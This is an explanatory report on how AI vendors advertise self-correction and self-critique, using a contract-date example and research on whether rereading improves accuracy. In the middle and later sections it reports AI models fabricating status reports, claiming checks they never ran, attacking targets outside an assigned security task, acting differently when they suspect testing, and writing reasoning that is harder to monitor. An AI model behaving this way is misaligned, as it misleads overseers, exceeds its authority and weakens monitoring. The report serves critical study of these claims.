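# How AI vendors market self-correction and self-critique as safety guarantees

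## What do "self-correction", "self-critique" and "guarantee" mean?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence often present their products' ability to check their own work as a reason to trust them. A product may reread its answers, criticise them, compare several drafts or test finished software. Most of the terms for these features come from research on language models, where each has a fairly exact meaning, though researchers do not all agree on what it is. Advertising tends to blur the differences between these meanings, so buyers have trouble telling a check that reduces mistakes on average from one that rules them out.

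### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. Given a request, called a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. It doesn't look facts up unless someone has supplied a document or connected it to a search engine. It can produce a false date as easily as a true one, and the false date reads just as well.

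Hallucination usually means output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after initial training. The second cause is how developers score models. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

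The same paper has a result that bears on self-checking. Take a model's own probabilities and use them to sort statements into valid and invalid. Under the paper's assumptions, the rate at which the model generates errors is then at least roughly twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

So judging is in one sense easier than writing, and much of the interest in self-correction rests on the hope that a model can recognise a mistake it failed to avoid. But the inequality also means that some writing errors come from an inability to judge. If a model cannot distinguish a true birthday from a false one, there is little reason to expect that reviewing its answer will help.

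A hallucination can be wrong about the world, as with birthdays, or it can contradict the text in the prompt, as in the running example here. Suppose a company asks a model to summarise a supply contract. Clause 14 sets 30 September 2027 as the last day for giving notice; without notice, the contract renews on 31 December 2027. The summary gives 31 December as the last day for notice. The model may have confused the two dates, or it may have relied on a pattern from training, since many contracts have deadlines at the end of the year. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier research in which models relied on whether a statement was familiar from training instead of on the text in the prompt.

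### Agents, system cards and judges

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes agents as taking actions across software, browsers and other tools. An agent might open the contract, summarize it, save the summary to the company's records and put the deadline in somebody's calendar, whereas a chatbot would only return the summary.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a technical report on how a developer builds, evaluates and deploys an AI system, including its safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than two hundred pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to coding. A card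 goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published this one on September 1, 2026, and had released the next version by November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Tests on this scale produce far more output than people can read, so developers often have another language model, called an LLM judge, do the grading. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, an older OpenAI model reads the new model's written reasoning and flags cases where thoughts about being graded or monitored seem to have shaped its behaviour. An LLM judge can also be wrong, and its mistakes affect any error rate calculated from its verdicts.

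### Five mechanisms under similar names

The simplest way for a product to check its own answer is to have the model review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tests this with three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second asks the model to review that answer, and the third repeats the original question along with the review. One version of the review prompt begins, "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." The written review is a self-critique, and the whole procedure is self-correction. The paper calls it intrinsic self-correction when the model works without outside feedback. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2024), a survey of the field, also describes systems that revise an answer without first writing a review, and others that correct individual reasoning steps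 before the answer is finished.

Rereading could well catch the wrong date in the contract summary, because the contract is still in the prompt and the model may not make the same mistake again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Here the model would have to notice that something is wrong, identify the notice date as the error, and change it to 30 September. But rereading gives the model no new information, so if it misread clause 14 the first time, it may misread it again and approve the summary. It may also introduce an error into a correct summary, as Huang and colleagues saw with models from 2023.

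With self-consistency, a product instead collects several answers to the same request and keeps the most common one. The answers can differ because a model usually picks its words partly at random. If four of five summaries of the contract give 30 September and one gives 31 December, the vote removes the error. But if the layout of clause 14 misleads the model most of the time, the vote selects the wrong date. Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction, because it revises no answer and assumes that the model is already right reasonably often. They do count debate, in which several models, or several copies of one, criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues disagree about debate between copies, which they consider closer to a vote counted by the models than to a critique.

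In constitutional training, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, the criticism happens before the product reaches any customer. The model criticises and revises sample answers, or ranks them, according to a list of written principles, and the developer then trains the model on the results. This cannot catch the wrong date in this contract, because the criticism is over by the time the company uploads it. It can change the model's habits, perhaps making it readier to point out that a contract contains two dates that a reader could confuse, if the principles or sample answers touch on anything of the sort. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) lists this training as a kind of correction, whereas Kamoi and colleagues reserve "self-correction" for what happens while a model is answering and include only the method's revision step. A customer who reads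 that a product "critiques itself" therefore cannot tell from the phrase whether anything will criticise the answer he gets.

Self-verification here means that an agent finishes a task and then tests or inspects the result before reporting that it is done. (The 2023 survey lists a different method, also called "Self-Verification", that re-ranks candidate answers.) In the contract case, the agent might confirm that the summary file exists and opens, that every date in it is a real calendar date, and that the calendar entry matches the summary. Those checks would catch a failed save or a deadline of 31 September, but they would pass 31 December because the file and the calendar agree on it. The agent chooses its own tests, so a misunderstanding that affected the work can also affect the tests. In programming, *FeatureArc* (2026) found misread specifications and wrong logic behind many of the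 cases where an agent's own tests passed but the work was wrong. Having the right test is also not enough. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) separately measures whether an agent starts a check, whether the check exposes an error, and whether the agent then repairs it. An agent can also report a check that it never ran, which is a form of overclaiming.

The last kind is the external check, which relies on something other than the model that wrote the output. Kamoi and colleagues list programs that run code, proof assistants (software that checks each step of a formal proof), search engines, human feedback and stronger models. Which errors an external check catches depends on its design. A simple program could search the contract for each date in the summary. It would catch a date the model had made up but miss the error in the example, because 31 December does appear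 in the contract, as the renewal date. A program that compared the summary's notice date with the text of clause 14 would catch that error. So would a formal rule that notice must come before renewal, but it would accept any date before renewal, including 30 August. A second model from another developer might read the clause correctly, or might make the same mistake as the first. If the parties moved the deadline in a later letter that nobody uploaded, all of these checks would approve the old date.

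A check is external when something other than the model's own judgment settles the verdict, as when a program compares the date in the model's answer with the date in the contract, character by character. If the model instead rereads the contract and concludes that the date is fine, the check is still internal, even though the contract is in the prompt.

### What a seller can claim, and what would show it

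Sellers can promise different things about the same mechanism. "Our product rereads every summary" describes an activity. "Rereading reduces wrong dates" claims an improvement. "No more than one summary in a thousand contains a wrong date" is a guarantee, at least if the seller specifies which contracts it covers and under what conditions.

An activity is easy to prove. Logs are enough if they record that the check ran on every summary, but they don't show whether it found anything.

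To show an improvement, the seller needs to compare summaries of the same contracts made with and without the check, using a grader who does not know which is which. Kamoi and colleagues insist that the first answer be the best the system can produce, because otherwise the check gets credit for fixing avoidable mistakes. For example, if the review prompt tells the model to quote the notice clause and the original prompt did not, the gain may come from that instruction, which the seller could have given at the start. Some early experiments told the system when its answer was right, so it stopped revising at the ideal moment, but customers don't have that information. Rereading also takes extra runs of the model, and Huang and colleagues argue that the check should be compared with another method that uses the same number of runs, such as a vote among separate answers. Finally, the seller has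 to count the right dates that the check changed to wrong ones.

A real improvement can still leave many errors. If a check reduces the share of contract summaries with a wrong date from 4 percent to 2 percent, a company that summarizes 5,000 contracts should still expect about 100 summaries with a wrong date, and it will not know which ones.

A guarantee needs either a proof or a great deal of testing. Suppose the true rate of wrong dates is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a seller who tests 300 contracts and finds no errors can say only that the rate is below about 1 percent, with the usual 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one error in ten thousand, the seller would need about 30,000 summaries without an error. The figure also holds only for contracts like those in the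 sample, so tests on English supply agreements are little evidence of how the product handles German leases.

OpenAI is fairly careful about this in the GPT-6 Astra card. It states that finding no failures in its tests of whether the model respects restrictions does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Its hallucination test uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and the card warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use. A test built from hard cases can reasonably show that a new model does better than an old one on such cases, but it is not meant to put a bound on the error rate.

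Proof can also support a guarantee, within narrow limits. A program that blocks every summary containing a date that isn't in the contract can guarantee that no such summary gets through, provided the program is correct. The guarantee covers only that property, so the summary in the example would pass and the company would still miss its deadline.

### Three things called "safety"

A wrong date in a contract summary is a failure of factual reliability. Developers also use "safety" to mean that a model refuses harmful requests, such as help with fraud, or that an agent does only what the user or employer has allowed. An agent that read the contract correctly but sent the notice of termination without asking anyone would have exceeded its authority.

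Publishers often put all of this under one heading. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports on a "safety evaluations hub" that brings together hallucination rates, harmful content, obedience to instructions and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The system cards keep the tests separate, which is useful because the results can move in different directions. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. When answering factual questions from memory, it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor, Mythos 5, because it declined to answer less often. Whether Anthropic's figures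 show that the new model is "safer" therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant.

The mechanisms do not correspond neatly to these senses either. Developers can write principles for constitutional training about refusing harmful requests, honesty or both. A vote among five summaries does not stop an agent from sending a letter. OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent, has a feature called Auto-review in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. This external check on the agent's actions would not affect whether the notice date in a summary is right.

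## What do vendors say about products that check themselves?

Vendors mostly say that the product tests, reviews or questions its work, without giving a figure for the errors that remain. When they claim an improvement, they usually compare a new model with the same company's last one. None of the examples below is an outright guarantee, though some of the wording could easily be mistaken for one. Most of the examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they are only a selection, so they cannot show how common each kind of claim is across the industry.

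### Agents that check their own work

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model it released in November 2026, repeatedly mentions self-checking. Anthropic opens the list of uses by writing that the model "questions and verifies its own work". It says that in coding the model "tests its own work as it goes", and that in data analysis it checks that each change had the expected effect, "without much pushing". These claims describe what the model does, and they are believable, since a programming agent can run its code and a machine-learning experiment produces a number to compare with the last one. But Anthropic gives no figure on the page for how many faults the checks catch or miss.

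Anthropic makes a bolder claim about agents. It writes that the model "keeps itself honest on long runs", and explains that it sets up controls and points out any result it can't reproduce. (A control is a run whose correct outcome is known in advance, so a wrong outcome exposes a faulty setup.) These are good habits from experimental science, and describing them is again an activity claim. But "keeps itself honest" describes a result, and Anthropic doesn't qualify it with "usually". The habits can't produce that result on their own, because if the model misread clause 14 the same way every time, its wrong answer would still reproduce.

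Anthropic also claims on the page that Fable 5.2 is more willing to question conclusions it has inherited, and so finds root causes that earlier models miss. In the table of benchmark results that follows, Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 throughout. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, it scores 49.1 percent, up from 32.4 percent. These results are good evidence that the new model does better work, but the scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from catching more mistakes and how much from making fewer in the first place.

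Anthropic lists all of this under the heading "Use cases". Another heading, "Safeguards", covers misuse in cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic's filters send many requests to less capable models. So Anthropic markets self-checking here as a reason the model gets more done, not as a safety feature. Further down, it recommends Fable 5.2 for technical work "where judgment and accuracy matter most".

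A buyer who wants to know how good that judgment is has to look in the system card's chapter on biological threats, which a bank considering the model for financial analysis would have little reason to read. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from that chapter about an exercise in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment": the model cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. The second fault matters for self-checking because the model was misjudging its own ideas.

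Vendors use much the same wording for office work. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes the earlier Fable 5 as carrying out long tasks by itself, "testing and evaluating its results as it goes". One example is redlining (marking proposed changes in) several contracts in a folder. An agent can test a program by running it to see whether it crashes, but it is less clear how it would test changes to a contract. Unless somebody supplies a checklist or another reader, the agent has only its own judgment for deciding whether the changes are right.

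Customer testimonials can claim more than the vendor does. VKTR, a news site, quotes Yusuke Kaji of the Japanese company Rakuten, who says that "at the highest effort" Fable 5 "reflects on and validates its own work". He adds that this makes highly autonomous operations possible. Kaji treats the self-check as a reason to supervise less, which is a much larger claim than saying that the model checks its work. He also limits his claim to the highest effort setting. Effort controls how much work the model puts into a request, and more of it takes more time and money.

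### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic is more precise in its documentation for developers. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide to writing instructions for that model, recommends the effort setting "high" for most tasks and a higher one only for the most demanding. A customer who follows this advice may therefore not get the behavior Rakuten described. Anthropic does say in the guide that higher effort "often produces excellent verification behavior", which is consistent with Rakuten's testimonial but adds the qualifier "often".

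For long tasks, Anthropic also advises developers in the guide to explicitly have the model set up a method for checking its work and run it at regular intervals. It recommends giving the check to separate copies of the model that haven't seen the conversation in which the work was done, and having them compare the result with the specification. Anthropic writes that these "tend to outperform self-critique", but gives no numbers to support this hedged claim of improvement. It is still a useful admission, from a company that sells self-checking models, that a fresh copy of a model usually checks work better than the copy that did it.

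Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to check every statement about its progress against an actual tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic makes no stronger claim of improvement in the guide. However, the developer has to add the instruction, and some fabricated reports remained. The claim also implies that the model sometimes invented progress without the instruction, at least on those tasks.

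This advice doesn't automatically apply to other models, and Anthropic advises nearly the opposite for its cheaper model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic says Opus 5 is better at checking its own work and that developers should drop verification instructions written for earlier models, because those instructions make it check too much. The same article describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. Both can be true, because an agent can test its code diligently and still state a false date from memory that running the code wouldn't catch. A buyer who takes "better checks its own work" to mean "makes fewer things up" could therefore choose the wrong model.

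### Models that "recognize their mistakes"

OpenAI places self-correction closer to its safety claims. In the training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models, which produce a long internal text before they answer, learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes". In the next sentence, it says that reasoning allows the models to follow its guidelines and policies. It then concludes that they give more helpful answers and "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules".

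The passage says that the model notices its mistakes and that it is safer. OpenAI doesn't quite say that the first causes the second, though a quick reader will infer it. Instead, it links reasoning in general to following policy. Self-correction could plausibly play a part, since a model that starts planning a harmful answer, remembers the policy and stops has in a sense corrected itself. But recognizing a disguised attempt at fraud takes a different skill from noticing a wrong date.

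Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques aimed at robustness. It also reports fewer factual errors in conversations where users had complained of them. Neither test measures how often the model catches its own mistakes, so neither can show that self-correction caused the improvement. The training section describes self-correction only in general terms, for OpenAI's reasoning models as a group, and gives no rate for Astra or any other model.

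The nearest qualification comes six sections later, in the chapter on alignment. There OpenAI describes a test of whether its models mislead users at the end of coding tasks, for example by reporting checks they never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates don't reflect ordinary use. Still, someone who read only the training section would not learn that reasoning models trained to recognize their mistakes sometimes report checks they haven't made.

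### "The most intelligent and aligned model in the world"

That phrase comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a forum post of September 3, 2026. "Aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its users and developers intend and stays within what they have allowed. Like claims about self-checking, the claim that a model is aligned gives customers a reason to leave it alone with a task. 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, ‘the world’s most intelligent and aligned model’* quotes OpenAI telling customers that they can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

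"Most aligned in the world" is the broadest kind of improvement claim, since it compares Astra with every other model. OpenAI's launch page gives the figures behind the claim, which are all rates of bad behaviour on the company's own tests, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes when using a computer, model alone | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
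| The same, with automatic review | 1.8% | 4.3% | no result | no result |
| Trying to get around a refused command | 0.00% | 0.29% | no result | no result |
| Attacking a decoy during a security task | 0.0% | 48.2% | no result | no result |
| Misstating its own abilities | 4.2% | 12.2% | no result | no result |

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large and consistent, but there is less evidence comparing it with other companies' models. Only one of the five tests includes any, and they are all Anthropic's. (An older Anthropic model, Fable 5, scored 18.3 percent on it.) OpenAI's comparison also has a column for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it shows no results for these tests. In the body of the page, OpenAI claims only that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models it tested. The figures support that claim on the test that includes Anthropic's models, but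 they don't support the headline, which also covers models OpenAI did not test and kinds of behaviour for which it tested only its own models.

About a week after the launch, OpenAI repeated the superlative on its page for business customers and gave the computer-use result in relative terms, saying that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is correct for the models without their usual protections, which OpenAI explains on the launch page it left out to make the comparison fair. But its customers normally use the models with protections switched on. With automatic review, the rates are 1.8 percent for Astra and 4.3 percent for Sol, so Astra's advantage shrinks to about 58 percent. The older model gained much more from review, which a business deciding whether to upgrade would want to know. OpenAI says on the business page that review improved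 both models, but doesn't give the rates there.

The zeros in the table need more care than the other figures because a reader can mistake "never in our test" for "never". OpenAI built the decoy test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on very hard security problems. The test gives the model a similar problem and a chance to cheat by attacking a machine outside the assignment, which Astra never did. OpenAI warns in the system card that this result gives limited evidence about other tasks, and another test in the card shows why.

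The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its behavior. The two results are compatible, but someone who had read only the launch page would not expect the 12 percent rate.

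A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes both good and bad results weaker evidence. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. To its credit, OpenAI printed this conclusion in its own card, but a customer would have to read far into the document to find it.

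The most important qualification concerns the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring systems read to catch misconduct. On the launch page, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, based on tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. In the system card, OpenAI goes further and describes a substantial decrease in monitorability. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to write less. If the trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident in its current systems' ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour. The page for business customers includes the superlative and the 89 percent figure but doesn't mention monitorability.

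OpenAI's change log also shows that the company expanded its caveats about tests without failures on September 9, six days after it published the card. The change was good, but much of the press coverage of a launch appears on the first day, as 9to5Google's headline did.

Anthropic made a more modest claim about alignment when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the system card. This claim is limited to one named assessment, and anyone can look up the comparison. But the cards also have gaps. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2. According to the card, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated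 audit, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the paper, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far, or in which direction, to adjust the audit results.

### Vendors who tell the customer to check

Anthropic's help page *Reduce hallucinations* (October 2025 version) contains the plainest denial of a guarantee. Its suggested techniques include rereading an answer, comparing several answers, and telling the model to find a supporting quotation for each of its claims and withdraw any claim without one. Anthropic says these techniques "significantly reduce hallucinations" but "don't eliminate them entirely", and tells readers always to validate critical information, especially when the stakes are high.

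So anyone who reads the improvement claim also reads its limit, because both are in the same sentence. Anthropic is less careful in the page's introduction, where it promises techniques to minimize hallucinations and "ensure Claude's outputs are accurate and trustworthy". Taken literally, "ensure" is a guarantee, which Anthropic withdraws at the end of the October 2025 version. Anthropic kept the "ensure" sentence in the November 2026 version. It describes the individual techniques more cautiously: comparing several answers "could indicate" hallucinations, and feeding an answer back "can catch" inconsistencies. Anthropic gives no figure on the page to support "significantly", so developers who want to know how much a technique helps with their own documents will have to measure it.

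Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and other professionals, is careful in a different way. It advises that professionals must still review AI output to catch hallucinations before they get into a project or case, and that AI should assist people, not replace them. This makes the customer responsible for checking. The company says only that this review can help, and doesn't promise how well it will work. But it also writes that language models can continuously "learn" to improve their answers, which a lawyer could take to mean that the product corrects itself with use, as a trainee would. In general, a model doesn't change until its developer retrains it, although a product can store notes or corrections and supply them with later requests.

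Other legal vendors focus more on what the software does. LexisNexis advertises that its assistant Protégé reviews its own work, an activity claim like the ones for Fable 5.2. On OpenAI's launch page, Niko Grupen of Harvey, another legal AI company, says that in early tests Astra pointed out unsupported assumptions and was a marked improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. That is an improvement claim, though Grupen gives no figure. Flagging an assumption also leaves the lawyer to resolve it, which is arguably a safer selling point than a review that approves the work without comment.

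In a testimonial on OpenAI's page for businesses, Silas Alberti of Cognition, the maker of the programming agent Devin, says that Astra "improved testing right out of the box". His reasons are that the videos of the tests are easier to follow and the reports are clearer and shorter. These changes help the person who has to decide whether to accept the work, but they aren't evidence that the tests find more bugs. Alberti doesn't say that they do, though a reader could easily take "improved testing" to mean that.

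### Productivity, safety and guarantees

Vendors tend to market a model's checks on its own work as a productivity feature and external checks as a safety feature. On OpenAI's page for businesses, for example, Alberti's praise for testing appears under a heading about complex work, while automatic review appears under "More safety and control for consequential work", next to rules that make the agent ask for approval. Anthropic similarly lists self-verification among the uses of Fable 5.2 and its filters among the safeguards. Microsoft's Correction and Critique and Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks are also external. The main exception is the Astra card's passage on recognizing mistakes.

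The division is reasonable, but it means that developers test the features they call safety features at length and publish the results with warnings about what the tests can't show, while a feature they call productive gets a line on a product page. A buyer who cares about the dates in a contract summary is relying on that line. OpenAI also acknowledges on its launch page that monitoring "cannot replace alignment" and that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic includes no such caveat alongside its statements that Fable 5.2 verifies its own work, although extra checking has drawbacks too, as the advice about Opus 5 shows.

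Relative figures can make a product sound closer to a guarantee than it is. OpenAI writes on the launch page that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own abilities, but a table further down shows that it still did so 4.2 percent of the time, or about once in 24. In the overview of the system card, OpenAI also says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The counts, given much later in the card, were 34 for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, which are very low for both models. The card reports alongside them, but not in the overview, that the same LLM judge flagged Astra for some lesser fault in 13.62 percent of tasks, or nearly one in seven, down from 19.46 percent. OpenAI's examples of these faults include overstating confidence and claiming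 more success than the work achieved, which a self-checking agent might have been expected to catch.

When vendors use the language of guarantees, their promises are usually vague. Anthropic says on the Fable 5.2 page that it tests its models to "ensure they meet Anthropic's standards for safety, security, and reliability", which commits it to standards that it sets itself. OpenAI says on its launch page that Astra can build a website and then check the interface to make sure that every function works smoothly, which describes the aim of the check but not its success rate. Neither statement includes a number that a customer could hold the company to.

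The best candidate for a real guarantee in Anthropic's material comes from its announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though the company doesn't advertise it as self-checking. Anthropic says the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they rewrote it in a form that a proof assistant can check. If the proof assistant accepts it, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, whatever mistakes the model made along the way. That is much stronger evidence of correctness than a claim that a model "verifies its own work", because nobody has to trust the model's assessment of itself.

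## Does a model become more accurate when it rereads its answer?

A model sometimes becomes more accurate when it rereads its answer. The change in accuracy depends on how often the first answer is right, how often the review corrects a wrong answer, and how often it makes a right answer wrong.

### The arithmetic of a second look

In intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then writes a final version, all without outside help.

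Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that it spoils a right one. Then:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A model's accuracy after rereading depends on how many right answers survive the review and how many wrong ones it fixes. Suppose the review fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If a model summarises 1,000 contracts and gets the notice date right in 900, the review fixes 30 of the 100 wrong summaries but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though the review is six times as likely to fix a given wrong summary as to spoil a given right one. If a weaker model gets only 600 right at first, the same review fixes 120 and spoils 30, and accuracy rises from 60% to 69%.

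The review raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 0.857 here. If the two rates stayed the same, each further round would move accuracy closer to 0.857, whether it started above or below. A more accurate model therefore needs a reviewer that spoils a smaller share of right answers. For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, a review that fixes 30 percent of the mistakes lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about one right answer in 330.

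### The 2023 experiments

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each model reviewed its answers twice, and the table shows the percentage it got right at each stage.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
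|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the test's wrong options, which often look relevant, so an instruction to find problems can push the model to switch to another option. When they instead asked a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, to verify its GSM8K answer and explain, it lost half a point rather than the 3.5 points it lost when told to find problems, but none of their wordings improved accuracy.

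Earlier researchers had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. They had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right. This sets *w* to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Without the key, it fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review. Even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test if the key were used this way, because the guesser would try again only when the last option was wrong.

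Huang and colleagues traced another earlier gain to a poor first prompt. The model was given 20 to 30 concepts to use in a text, but the original prompt didn't make clear that it had to include all of them. During review, the model was asked to add the missing ones, and coverage rose from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8 percent without review, and adding review lowered that to 75.1 percent.

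They limited their conclusion to reasoning. A model may be better at recognising an offensive reply than at finding a mistake in its own logic, which is one reason to treat training on written principles separately.

### What later comparisons found

Newer experiments suggest that models can sometimes correct themselves. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some of the gains were very large.

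Two of Zhang's results, both for versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, illustrate the formula. The small version initially got 17.4 percent of GSM8K questions right. The review fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. The large version initially got 89 percent of BoolQ questions right. The review fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 right ones, lowering accuracy by 1.1 points. In both cases, the review fixed 35 percent of the wrong answers. The large version had a smaller share of its right answers spoiled (5.4 percent against 19.1), but it had so many right answers that more were spoiled than wrong ones were fixed.

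The 25.5-point gain is suspicious, though. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same small model on a sample of GSM8K problems, and it got about 82 percent right without any review. Something in Zhang's setup probably made the first answers less accurate, and the review then recovered part of that loss.

Rereading can raise a model's score in a way that has little to do with reasoning. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if the model runs out of space or uses the wrong format. A second attempt gives the model another chance to give a readable answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated these cases from those in which the program could read both answers. Where unreadable answers were common, they accounted for more of the change in accuracy than real changes of answer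 did. When the researchers forced the models' existing reasoning to end in a readable answer, typically about 71 percent of the apparent formatting effect disappeared. Most of the models were small. On two much larger ones, revision seemed to add as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable. The evidence from the larger models is weaker because it comes from only five tests.

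Better formatting could help a customer whose software expects a date in a particular place, but it isn't evidence that the model detected its misreading of clause 14.

Tie and colleagues built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare many ways of correcting an answer. In one of them, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them and then revises. This raised the average GSM8K score across several models from 86.5 to 92.2 percent but lowered their average on a commonsense test from 80.0 to 78.5. Another method, Reflexion, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K when the models used it without outside tools. A product page that mentions "self-correction" could mean either kind of method.

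Chain-of-Verification gained most on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where it raised the average score from 18.6 to 37.4 percent. But GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should score about 25 percent. If Tie and colleagues kept that format, a starting score below chance suggests unreadable answers or some other problem with the setup. On GSM8K, models told only to reason step by step scored 92.0 percent, achieving nearly the whole gain without any review. Each test had only about 100 questions.

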